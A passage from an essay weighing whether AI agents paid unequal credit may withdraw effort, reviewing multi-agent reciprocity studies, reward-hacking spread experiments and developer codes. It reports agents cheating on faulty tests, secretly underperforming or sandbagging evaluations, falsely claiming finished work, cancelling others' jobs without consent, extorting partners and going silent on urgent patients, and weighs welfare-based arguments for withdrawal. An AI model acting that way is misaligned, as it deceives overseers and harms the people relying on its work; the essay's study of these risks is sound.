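All of this responds to B's conduct, not to B's earnings. Suppose A's lookups are worth 6 to B because B's firm handles larger orders, while B's are still worth 3 to A. If both help, A gains 2 per round and B gains 5. Under tit-for-tat, A keeps helping because B has never refused. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, A would prefer that both stop if its alpha (its weight on envy) is above two thirds. The argument from exploitation doesn't support stopping here, because A would lose 2 per round and has no misconduct to deter.

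In more complicated settings, an agent first has to work out whether its partner has cooperated. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes an agent that does this in the standard version of Coins, where cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour. The agent first learns two ways of playing, a cooperative one that maximises the two players' total reward and a selfish one.

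The agent starts each game by cooperating. When its partner makes an unexpected move, it simulates how the game would continue after that move and after the cooperative one. It adds the partner's estimated gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly until the partner loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating.

| Agent | Points when playing a copy of itself | Points against a selfish agent, relative to being selfish too | What a partner gains by cooperating with it instead of being selfish |
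|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Reciprocal | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the reciprocal agent made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Selfish learners trained against it learned to cooperate, while those trained against the always cooperative agent learned to exploit it. A partner that scored highly because many coins of its own colour happened to appear would add nothing to the running total. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that turned permanently selfish after the first unexpected move, but it scored only 2 with a copy of itself because it mistook harmless variations for defection.

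This method requires a standard of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the highest total payoff, which they think suits symmetric games, and suggest designers could substitute another standard, such as Fehr and Schmidt's. That could make earnings matter again, because B would violate a standard of equal shares by taking more than half. But the agent would still hold B responsible only for gains from B's own actions, so it would not blame B for the 70/30 split in the invoice job, which the firm set.

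### Reciprocity in groups and language models

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to groups of five agents. One agent is selfish, and the other four imitate it, losing reward for being either nicer or less nice than it is. One version of these imitators learns to measure niceness by how an agent's actions affect another's future rewards. In the game Cleanup, the selfish agent learned to lead cleaning trips that the imitators joined. Copies of that agent that continued learning without imitators soon cleaned less. The learned measure requires all agents to have the same actions and payoffs, which rules out games with unequal payoffs.

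In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired two kinds of agent with a selfish learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that always cooperated earned 0.7, while the learner earned 3.7. An agent that switched to defection when the learner defected taught it to cooperate, and together they earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. Withdrawing effort is less useful when the main problem is coordination.

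In a small version of Cleanup, the pair earned 18 with the always cooperative agent, 16 with the switching agent and 14 when both were selfish learners. The ranges for these scores overlap, but there is no sign that switching helped. The switching agent also tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative one did, so its withdrawal included attacks.

Language models can be exploited too. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025) found that models trained to raise their own reward became greedy in all three of the games they tested. In one game, players discuss how much they value some coins and then propose a split. Models trained to raise the joint reward earned 17.5 per round against greedy models, which earned 50.6.

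The researchers then used a training method that reinforces helping the partner when the model has recently done better than expected, and harming the partner when the model has done worse. These models earned 26.2 against greedy models, which earned 30.0, and 41.6 when paired with each other. A new model trained against them to maximise its own reward learned to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models.

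An agent can also withhold cooperation to extort others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language model that learned to manipulate another learning model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually. Its average reward was 3.96, while the other model's was 0.1, less than it would have received if both had always defected. A firm could guard against this by allowing only strategies that are never the first to refuse to cooperate, such as tit-for-tat and those that Glynatsi and colleagues studied.

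The argument gives no support to quiet underperformance, because B can't learn from a refusal that it doesn't notice.

### Reputation among strangers

Many agents will meet only once, so threatening to stop cooperating next time has no effect. Reputation can replace that threat if others learn how each agent behaved. Smit and Santos (2024) simulated this in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, with 45 learning agents in a majority group and 5 in a minority. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10.

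The results depend on which refusals count as justified. Under a norm called stern-judging, an agent gains a good reputation by helping agents with a good reputation or refusing to help those with a bad one, and gains a bad reputation by doing the opposite. This norm produced high levels of cooperation, and the two groups earned similar amounts. In another version, stern-judging applied only within groups, and any refusal to help a member of the other group counted as bad. The agents sometimes still learned to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited.

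Stern-judging also penalises agents that withdraw help because others earn more. If B has a good reputation and A refuses to help because B earns more, A gets a bad reputation, which gives others a reason to refuse to help A.

### When every user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent to a single coordinator agent that served everyone. In one task, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four agents tried to get software fixes into a release before a deadline. In a third, agents sought urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic.

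| Task and measure | Coordinator, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Separate agents that could exchange messages, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, percent of best possible value | 64 and 32 | 30 and 12 |
| Software release, percent of best possible value | 92 and 93 | 81 and 78 |
| Clinic, percent of cases handled successfully | 84 and 74 | 71 and 65 |

In the budget task, idleness was a bigger problem than exploitation. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study didn't test reactions to unequal pay, and nothing suggests that the idle agents were protesting. More idleness would hardly have helped them. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

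Some agents did give their partners a reason to retaliate. In the budget task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so retaliation might have protected one user but hurt the group.

Retaliation could also punish honest mistakes. In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. A strict tit-for-tat agent would have punished partners for messages they hadn't read. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, it honoured the request 46 percent of the time. This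 rose to 73 percent when the system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages.

The case for letting agents stop is strongest when no coordinator or lead agent is available, which is more likely when the principals are rivals. Even then, A would have its own principal's approval to withhold help from B. In the original invoice job, A and B work for the same firm, which can deal with either of them directly. If A only skims its invoices there, it withholds work from its own principal and protects nobody from exploitation.

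### Reduced effort as a signal

A firm may not realise that it has divided credit or computing time badly. If agents respond to a bad allocation by working less, output falls where the problem is, and the firm knows where to look. Employers learn about low wages in a similar way when their staff leave. This argument holds only if the agent knows something the firm doesn't, its reduced effort reveals this, and the information is worth the lost work.

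The agent may well know more than the firm. A might have noticed, for example, that B's invoices were easier to check. But a drop in A's effort is hard to interpret, because A may also miss more errors when batches are harder or the instructions have changed. Suppose 10 of every 100 splits are bad, and A misses more errors after 8 of these and after 18 of the 90 good splits. Then only 8 of the 26 increases in missed errors, or 31 percent, follow a bad split.

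If A instead filed a report in the same 26 cases, the firm would learn just as much without losing any checks. A report could also identify the split and explain what is wrong with it. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* makes a similar distinction between leaving an organisation, which shows that something is wrong, and complaining, which can explain what it is.

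One reply is that a language model gives up almost nothing by complaining, and a firm may dismiss the complaint as role-play. When A and B share a pot of money, A loses 2 by stopping work, so an A that stops evidently means its complaint. Hirschman likewise thought that complaints can carry more weight when people are able to leave.

But A's sacrifice shows only that its alpha exceeds 0.4. A would also stop if B had earned its 70 percent by doing more work, and with a lower alpha, A would carry on even if the firm had made a mistake. The firm can learn from A's willingness to lose money how much A dislikes the gap, but very little about whether the split is wrong. If the firm worries about empty complaints, it can check a sample of them.

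Silence is even harder to interpret, because a caller who gets no reply can't tell whether the agent has failed or is protesting. In one version of the clinic task, agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra couldn't message one another, and some stopped replying altogether. Paliskara and colleagues report that 75 calls to such agents went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time.

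The argument is more convincing if the firm ignores reports, since it may notice only when work stops. But A can stop openly and give its reason, which tells the firm more than skimming in secret would.

### The agent's own interests

The last argument would apply even if withdrawal did nothing for the firm or its customers:

1. A may have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.
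2. Anyone with interests should have some way out of treatment that harms them.
3. Getting less credit than B for equal work harms A.
4. A should therefore be free to work less.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, which could give them moral importance. It doesn't claim that any existing system definitely has moral importance, but it recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some language-model agents may already have wellbeing, if wellbeing consists of getting what one wants.

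Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took the opposite view in an August 2025 essay. He saw no evidence that existing systems are conscious and warned developers against making systems that seem conscious, because people would then campaign for the systems' rights. The philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts that AI sentience is possible but points out that models learn from human descriptions of feelings, so they can reproduce the signs of feelings without having them. A's complaint about the split would then be poor evidence that the split harms A.

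Supporters of precaution reply that uncertainty can justify safeguards that have few drawbacks. In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat app, partly because it was unsure whether the models have moral status. In earlier tests, Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called apparent distress when users persistently sought harmful content. The models may end a conversation only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when a user asks them to. Anthropic told them not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harm. The user can start a new conversation immediately.

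Anthropic's constitution for Claude also acknowledges that Claude can't quit as a human can and doesn't get paid, which would raise serious ethical concerns if Claude's interests matter morally. But neither these concerns nor Claude's ability to end abusive conversations implies that a model may put less effort into its work because another model gets more credit. Claude ends an abusive conversation openly because of how the user treats it, and ending the conversation stops that treatment.

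Whether A's complaint is similar depends on whether A would still object if the firm cut B's credit to 30 percent and left A's at 30. If so, the complaint is about A's own treatment, and a right to leave might cover it. If not, the complaint was only about B having more, and a right to escape harmful treatment doesn't obviously apply.

Unequal credit could harm an agent that wants equal credit or suffers when it gets less than another agent. But whether it does either may depend largely on its training. If envy makes an agent worse off, developers have a reason not to build it in.

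Some philosophers would object to that solution. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that if we create AI systems with human-like moral status, we should design them to respect themselves rather than to be content with a servile role. A self-respecting A might reasonably object to an unexplained 70/30 split even if its own share was adequate, much as a person can object to discrimination at a well-paid job. This is probably the best case for taking comparisons seriously, but it supports a right to get an explanation or to leave openly. Skimming its invoices would leave A in the same job with 30 percent of the credit.

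## Risks of withdrawal in deployed agents, and the alternatives

Much of the case against letting deployed agents withdraw effort rests on argument. None of the workplace studies measured the quality of an agent's work after it learned, partway through a job, that a colleague was getting more credit. The evidence is better on related behaviour, such as how cheating spreads between agents.

### Who bears the loss

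When the card sellers in Cohn and colleagues' study slowed down, the employer that had cut their pay lost the sales. With deployed agents, the loss may fall on someone other than whoever treated them unequally. Suppose the firm rents A and B from a platform that decides how to divide credit between them. If A responds to an unequal split by checking its invoices less carefully, the firm pays incorrect bills while the platform collects the same rent. The firm would also lose if A slowed down because a cloud provider had given B faster hardware.

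Withdrawal puts pressure on a party only if that party suffers from it, knows the cause and can change the split. In the original invoice job, the firm suffers from the withdrawal and can change the split. On a rented platform, it may suffer without knowing the cause or being able to change the split. This argument about incentives holds whatever makes the agent slow down.

### What a hidden slowdown does to information

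Suppose A's 500 invoices contain 10 errors, of which a careful check finds 9 and a skim finds 4. If A skims and admits it, the firm, knowing that a skim catches about 40 percent of errors, can estimate that the batch had about 10 errors and that about 6 remain. It can then order a second check.

If A files the invoices as fully checked, the firm assumes that A caught 90 percent of the errors and concludes that the batch held four or five, with almost none remaining. A misses the same 6 errors however it files the invoices, but filing them as fully checked also leads the firm to believe that its suppliers have become more accurate, and it may cut back on checking next month.

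Withdrawal does more damage when agents help supervise other agents. A reviewer that reduces its effort without saying so makes the work it reviews look cleaner than it is. If a model holds back during a test of its abilities, its developer may give it more freedom than it would have otherwise.

There is some evidence that agents hide such behaviour. Agents in Luo and colleagues' simulated offices sometimes claimed to have finished work they had not done. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that some models interfered with work they objected to, more often openly than covertly. Neither study shows that unequal credit triggers such behaviour.

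### Acting on a gap without knowing the reason

The example of 100 splits, 10 of them unjustified, also shows how easily an agent can withdraw by mistake. If it recognises 80 percent of the unjustified splits and wrongly flags 20 percent of the justified ones, 18 of its 26 withdrawals are errors. So many withdrawals are errors because justified splits are nine times as common as unjustified ones.

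The result depends heavily on how often the agent flags a justified gap:

| Justified gaps wrongly flagged | Withdrawals per 100 gaps | Withdrawals in error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 26 | 18 |
| 10 percent | 17 | 9 |
| 5 percent | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 percent | 8.9 | 0.9 |

The share of withdrawals made in error also depends on how many of the firm's gaps are unjustified. If 40 of the 100 were, the original agent would withdraw 32 times with good reason and 12 times in error.

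In the job with a shared pot, the total falls from 18 to 9 when A stops, so 26 stoppages destroy 234. Only 8 of them are well-founded, and each of those would have to bring a benefit of about 29 for the policy to break even. Correcting a split only moves money from B to A, so the benefit would have to come from bad splits that the firm avoids in future because it fears a stoppage.

A real agent may not do better than 80 and 20 percent, because A's log shows the shares but not the reasons for them. B may have had harder invoices, the firm may have carried over credit from last month, or the log may be wrong. A could therefore mistake a justified gap for an unfair one. People make the same mistake. Indian factory workers in Breza and colleagues' experiment worked less over pay gaps that reflected productivity when they could not observe that productivity. Rescaling rewards, as Demir and colleagues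 did, would prevent many false alarms, but it would also hide some unjustified gaps.

### How conduct spreads between agents

One agent's withdrawal could lead others to do the same. The best evidence on how misconduct spreads concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. Instead of cheating, an agent that could not complete the task as specified was supposed to abort and explain why.

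When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed. Among these agents, 94 percent cheated when the file contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the cheat may show agents a method that works. Evidence supports both explanations. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code stayed the same. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Catching the first offender therefore didn't prevent cheating by the rest of the team.

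Agents also cheated a little more after seeing only honest teammates fail. After seeing six such failures, 14 percent cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. This is the closest the experiments come to giving agents a grievance, because their teammates had followed the rules and got nothing for it. But the agents that cheated may just have learned that correct code would not pass.

Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six others. With one cheater planted at the start, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

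Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

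Results also differed by model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model that resists in one setting may therefore not resist in another.

Vaid did not test withdrawal of effort, but it might spread in a similar way, since an agent that sees skimmed work pass gets the same signal that the system tolerates it. However, cheating let Vaid's agents pass a faulty test that they could not pass honestly, and a careful invoice checker faces no such obstacle. Agents also can't copy skimming that they don't recognise. If A writes in the shared log that it is skimming because of the split, every agent that reads the log learns both the grievance and the response. Being open helps the firm but could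 also spread the behaviour, which is a reason for A to tell the firm directly instead.

### Identical copies and forged gaps

Firms often guard against errors by having two agents check the same work. Suppose each agent withdraws on 10 percent of days. If they do so independently, both withdraw on 1 percent of days. If they are copies of one model reading the same log, both may withdraw on the same 10 percent of days, and the second agent then gives no protection when the first withdraws.

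Vaid's results support part of this argument. One accepted cheat in the shared file raised cheating among copies of GPT-5.6 Luna from 44 to 96 percent, so a single entry can push nearly all copies of a model to behave the same way. The same change raised cheating among copies of GPT-5.6 Terra only from 17 to 58 percent. Running A and B on different models would therefore probably reduce the risk of losing both at once, but not eliminate it.

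If unequal shares recorded in the log can make A stop, anyone who can write to the log can trigger this. Suppose the firm actually splits the pot evenly, which leaves each agent with 9, but somebody changes A's share in the log to 30 percent. An envious A with an alpha of 0.5 would then stop, halving the total. The forger needs no access to A or to the firm's accounts. B's supplier might profit if the firm responded by giving B more of the work.

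No study covered here has tried this with forged pay figures. But Vaid planted the shared file in many of the experiments, and its contents strongly affected what agents did. A firm could show agents only figures from a source that nobody else can edit. It could instead hide the shares, but then A could not notice a real mistake.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline work openly but not to hold back in secret. Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, calls openness about holding back a good rule for people too. The constitution also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which a firm relies on when it plants known errors among its invoices to check an agent's work.

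This standard forbids A from skimming in secret, whatever its reason. Skimming openly would satisfy the rule on honesty, but that doesn't make unequal credit a good reason to skim. A conscientious objector usually objects to what the work would do, but A has no objection to checking invoices.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers and users. Its late 2025 versions also prohibit models from pursuing goals beyond what their instructions entail, such as accumulating computing resources. An A that slowed down to win a larger computing budget would break this rule even if it announced what it was doing.

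Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models may not conceal their actions or expand their goals on their own, and that any agent they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) adds that models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any breach of the code as a failure. Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment and plans to use the final code to guide development from 2027.

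The draft rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, while Anthropic's constitution leaves their moral status open. Secret underperformance would violate both documents, so a developer can forbid it without first deciding whether models have interests.

Critics of such deference point out that obedient models would serve bad managers who took over a firm, or a government that seized a developer, just as reliably as they served the people before them. Askell and colleagues concede that accepting human oversight can lead to worse results when defying it would have been right. The duties also fall mostly on the model. A must be honest with the firm about its effort, but these rules don't require the firm to tell A why it gets 30 percent. Schwitzgebel and Garza's worry about designing servile minds applies here too.

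These objections are strong against a rule that models must do whatever they are told, but much weaker against a ban on secrecy, because an agent can still refuse a bad order openly. A bad employer can replace an agent that refuses, whereas secret sabotage might have stopped the employer. But an agent allowed to deceive its principal whenever it feels sure of being right will also do so when it is sure but wrong, and the example of the 100 gaps shows how often that could happen.

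### Reporting the gap

An agent that reports a gap keeps working, but the firm then has to look into the report. A stoppage destroys a value of 9, so the firm loses less from reporting than from stopping as long as it spends less than 9 on each report.

The report should state the shares, the work each agent did as far as A can tell, and what A doesn't know. The firm can check a report like "B has 70 percent, we each checked 500 invoices, and I can't see a reason" in a minute. The firm must also not treat reports as a fault in the agent, or training may teach the next version not to report.

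Warnings also seem to work better before a cheat has been labelled accepted. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent could post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat, and 82 percent did if the file already labelled it accepted. Repeating the warning helped. With one cheater in an unlabelled file, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When an honest agent's explanation for aborting appeared in the file next to an accepted cheat, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the explanation.

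Those warnings concerned cheating and went to other agents, so they are only a rough guide to complaints about credit. They do suggest that A should raise the split before the firm approves it, and where somebody will read the message. The reader also needs the power to act. Vaid mentions a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

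### Refusing openly

An open refusal leaves as much work undone as a quiet stoppage, at least at first, but the firm knows which invoices remain and can reassign them if it has a replacement and enough time. If the replacement is another copy of A and reads the same log, it may refuse too.

The instructions should also give the agent an explicit way to stop. All of Vaid's agents had one, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the problem every time it saw that a cheat had been accepted. But copies of GPT-5.6 Luna mostly cheated anyway, so the option alone isn't enough.

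Refusal makes most sense when continuing would do harm. If the 30 percent share came with a computing budget too small to check invoices properly, A would be right to stop and say so, because the firm would otherwise pay for checks it wasn't getting. If the only problem is unequal credit, checking the next invoice is still just as worthwhile.

### Letting a coordinator change the split

A coordinator can remove the gap without losing any work. Moving 4 from B to A gives each 9 and keeps the total at 18. In Paliskara and colleagues' tasks, a single coordinator also did better than separate agents.

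The coordinator needs to check complaints before it acts on them. If it raised the share of every agent that complained in the example of the 100 gaps, it would correct 8 unjustified splits, miss 2 and make 18 justified splits unjustified. The firm would go from 10 unjustified splits to 20. Agents that learn from reward would also learn that complaining raises their share, and would presumably complain more often.

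To check a complaint, the coordinator needs a measure of each agent's contribution that the agents can't easily inflate. Counting opened invoices would reward skimming. Counting the planted errors each agent finds is better, since an agent has to read an invoice to find them. The coordinator also needs a rule for what counts as a fair share, and somebody has to choose it before the work starts. If the coordinator is itself an agent, a person should be able to review its decisions.

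### Contracts between agents

A coordinator is harder to arrange when the agents work for different principals, but contracts are an alternative. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add a step before a game begins. One agent proposes a contract specifying how much reward agents must transfer to one another under given conditions, and the others accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the transfers are binding.

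The delivery records that A and B look up for each other show how this works. A lookup costs 1 and is worth 3 to the other agent. In a single encounter, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. Now suppose they sign a contract under which any agent that refuses pays the other 2:

| Choices | A and B without the contract | A and B with the contract |
|---|---|---|
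| Both help | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Only A refuses | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| Both refuse | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the contract, each agent does better by helping, whatever the other does, as long as the payment is above 1. Tit-for-tat works only if the agents are likely enough to meet again, but the contract works even if they meet once, and neither agent has to withdraw help to punish the other.

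Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this. If every agent can observe the whole game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one where no agent could gain at any point by changing only its own plan) gives the highest possible total reward. They also trained agents with contracts in several social dilemmas. In a game like Cleanup, a contract can pay agents for the waste they clear and charge the others for it.

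The theorem concerns the total, not how the agents divide it. An agent that proposes a contract can demand an extra payment for itself, up to the point where the other would prefer no deal. For the lookups, it could demand an extra payment of almost 2 and leave the other with close to nothing. An envious agent might then reject the contract, as responders reject low offers in the ultimatum game. With an alpha of 0.4, it would reject any payoff below about 0.9 when the total is 4. Contracts can therefore replace withdrawal as a defence against free-riding, but the agents may still disagree over shares.

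In a 2024 follow-up with Mehul Damani, the same researchers showed that a richer set of contracts can raise the total reward even when agents see only part of the game. But learning is harder, because agents that try bad contracts early may learn to reject good ones. The researchers therefore first train agents to act under many different contracts, then train them to choose which ones to propose and accept.

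Effort is also difficult to write into a contract, because the other party often can't see it. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Dima Ivanov, Paul Dütting and colleagues, studies contracts that pay an agent for results instead. In the invoice job, the firm could plant 10 errors in A's half and pay for each one A finds. If a careful check finds 9 and a skim finds 4, and the careful check costs A 1 unit more than the skim, any payment above 0.2 units per error makes the careful check worthwhile.

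This assumes that payment affects what A does, which is true of a learning agent whose reward includes the payment. But *Artificial Effort* found that promising a language model money had no detectable effect on its accuracy. Contracts for language models may therefore have to work through their principals, who care about the money and can write the terms into the models' instructions. The principals then need someone to verify the results and enforce the payments, and must decide in advance how much an agent may commit on their behalf.

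A and B could also use a contract to share credit, but only if they sign it before the firm announces who gets the larger share. Before the announcement, each agent has an equal chance of getting 13 or 5, an average of 9. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would therefore lose nothing on average by agreeing to 9 each, and an inequity-averse agent would gain. Once B knows that it will get 13 and A will get 5, a selfish B has no reason to agree to an even split unless it expects A to stop.
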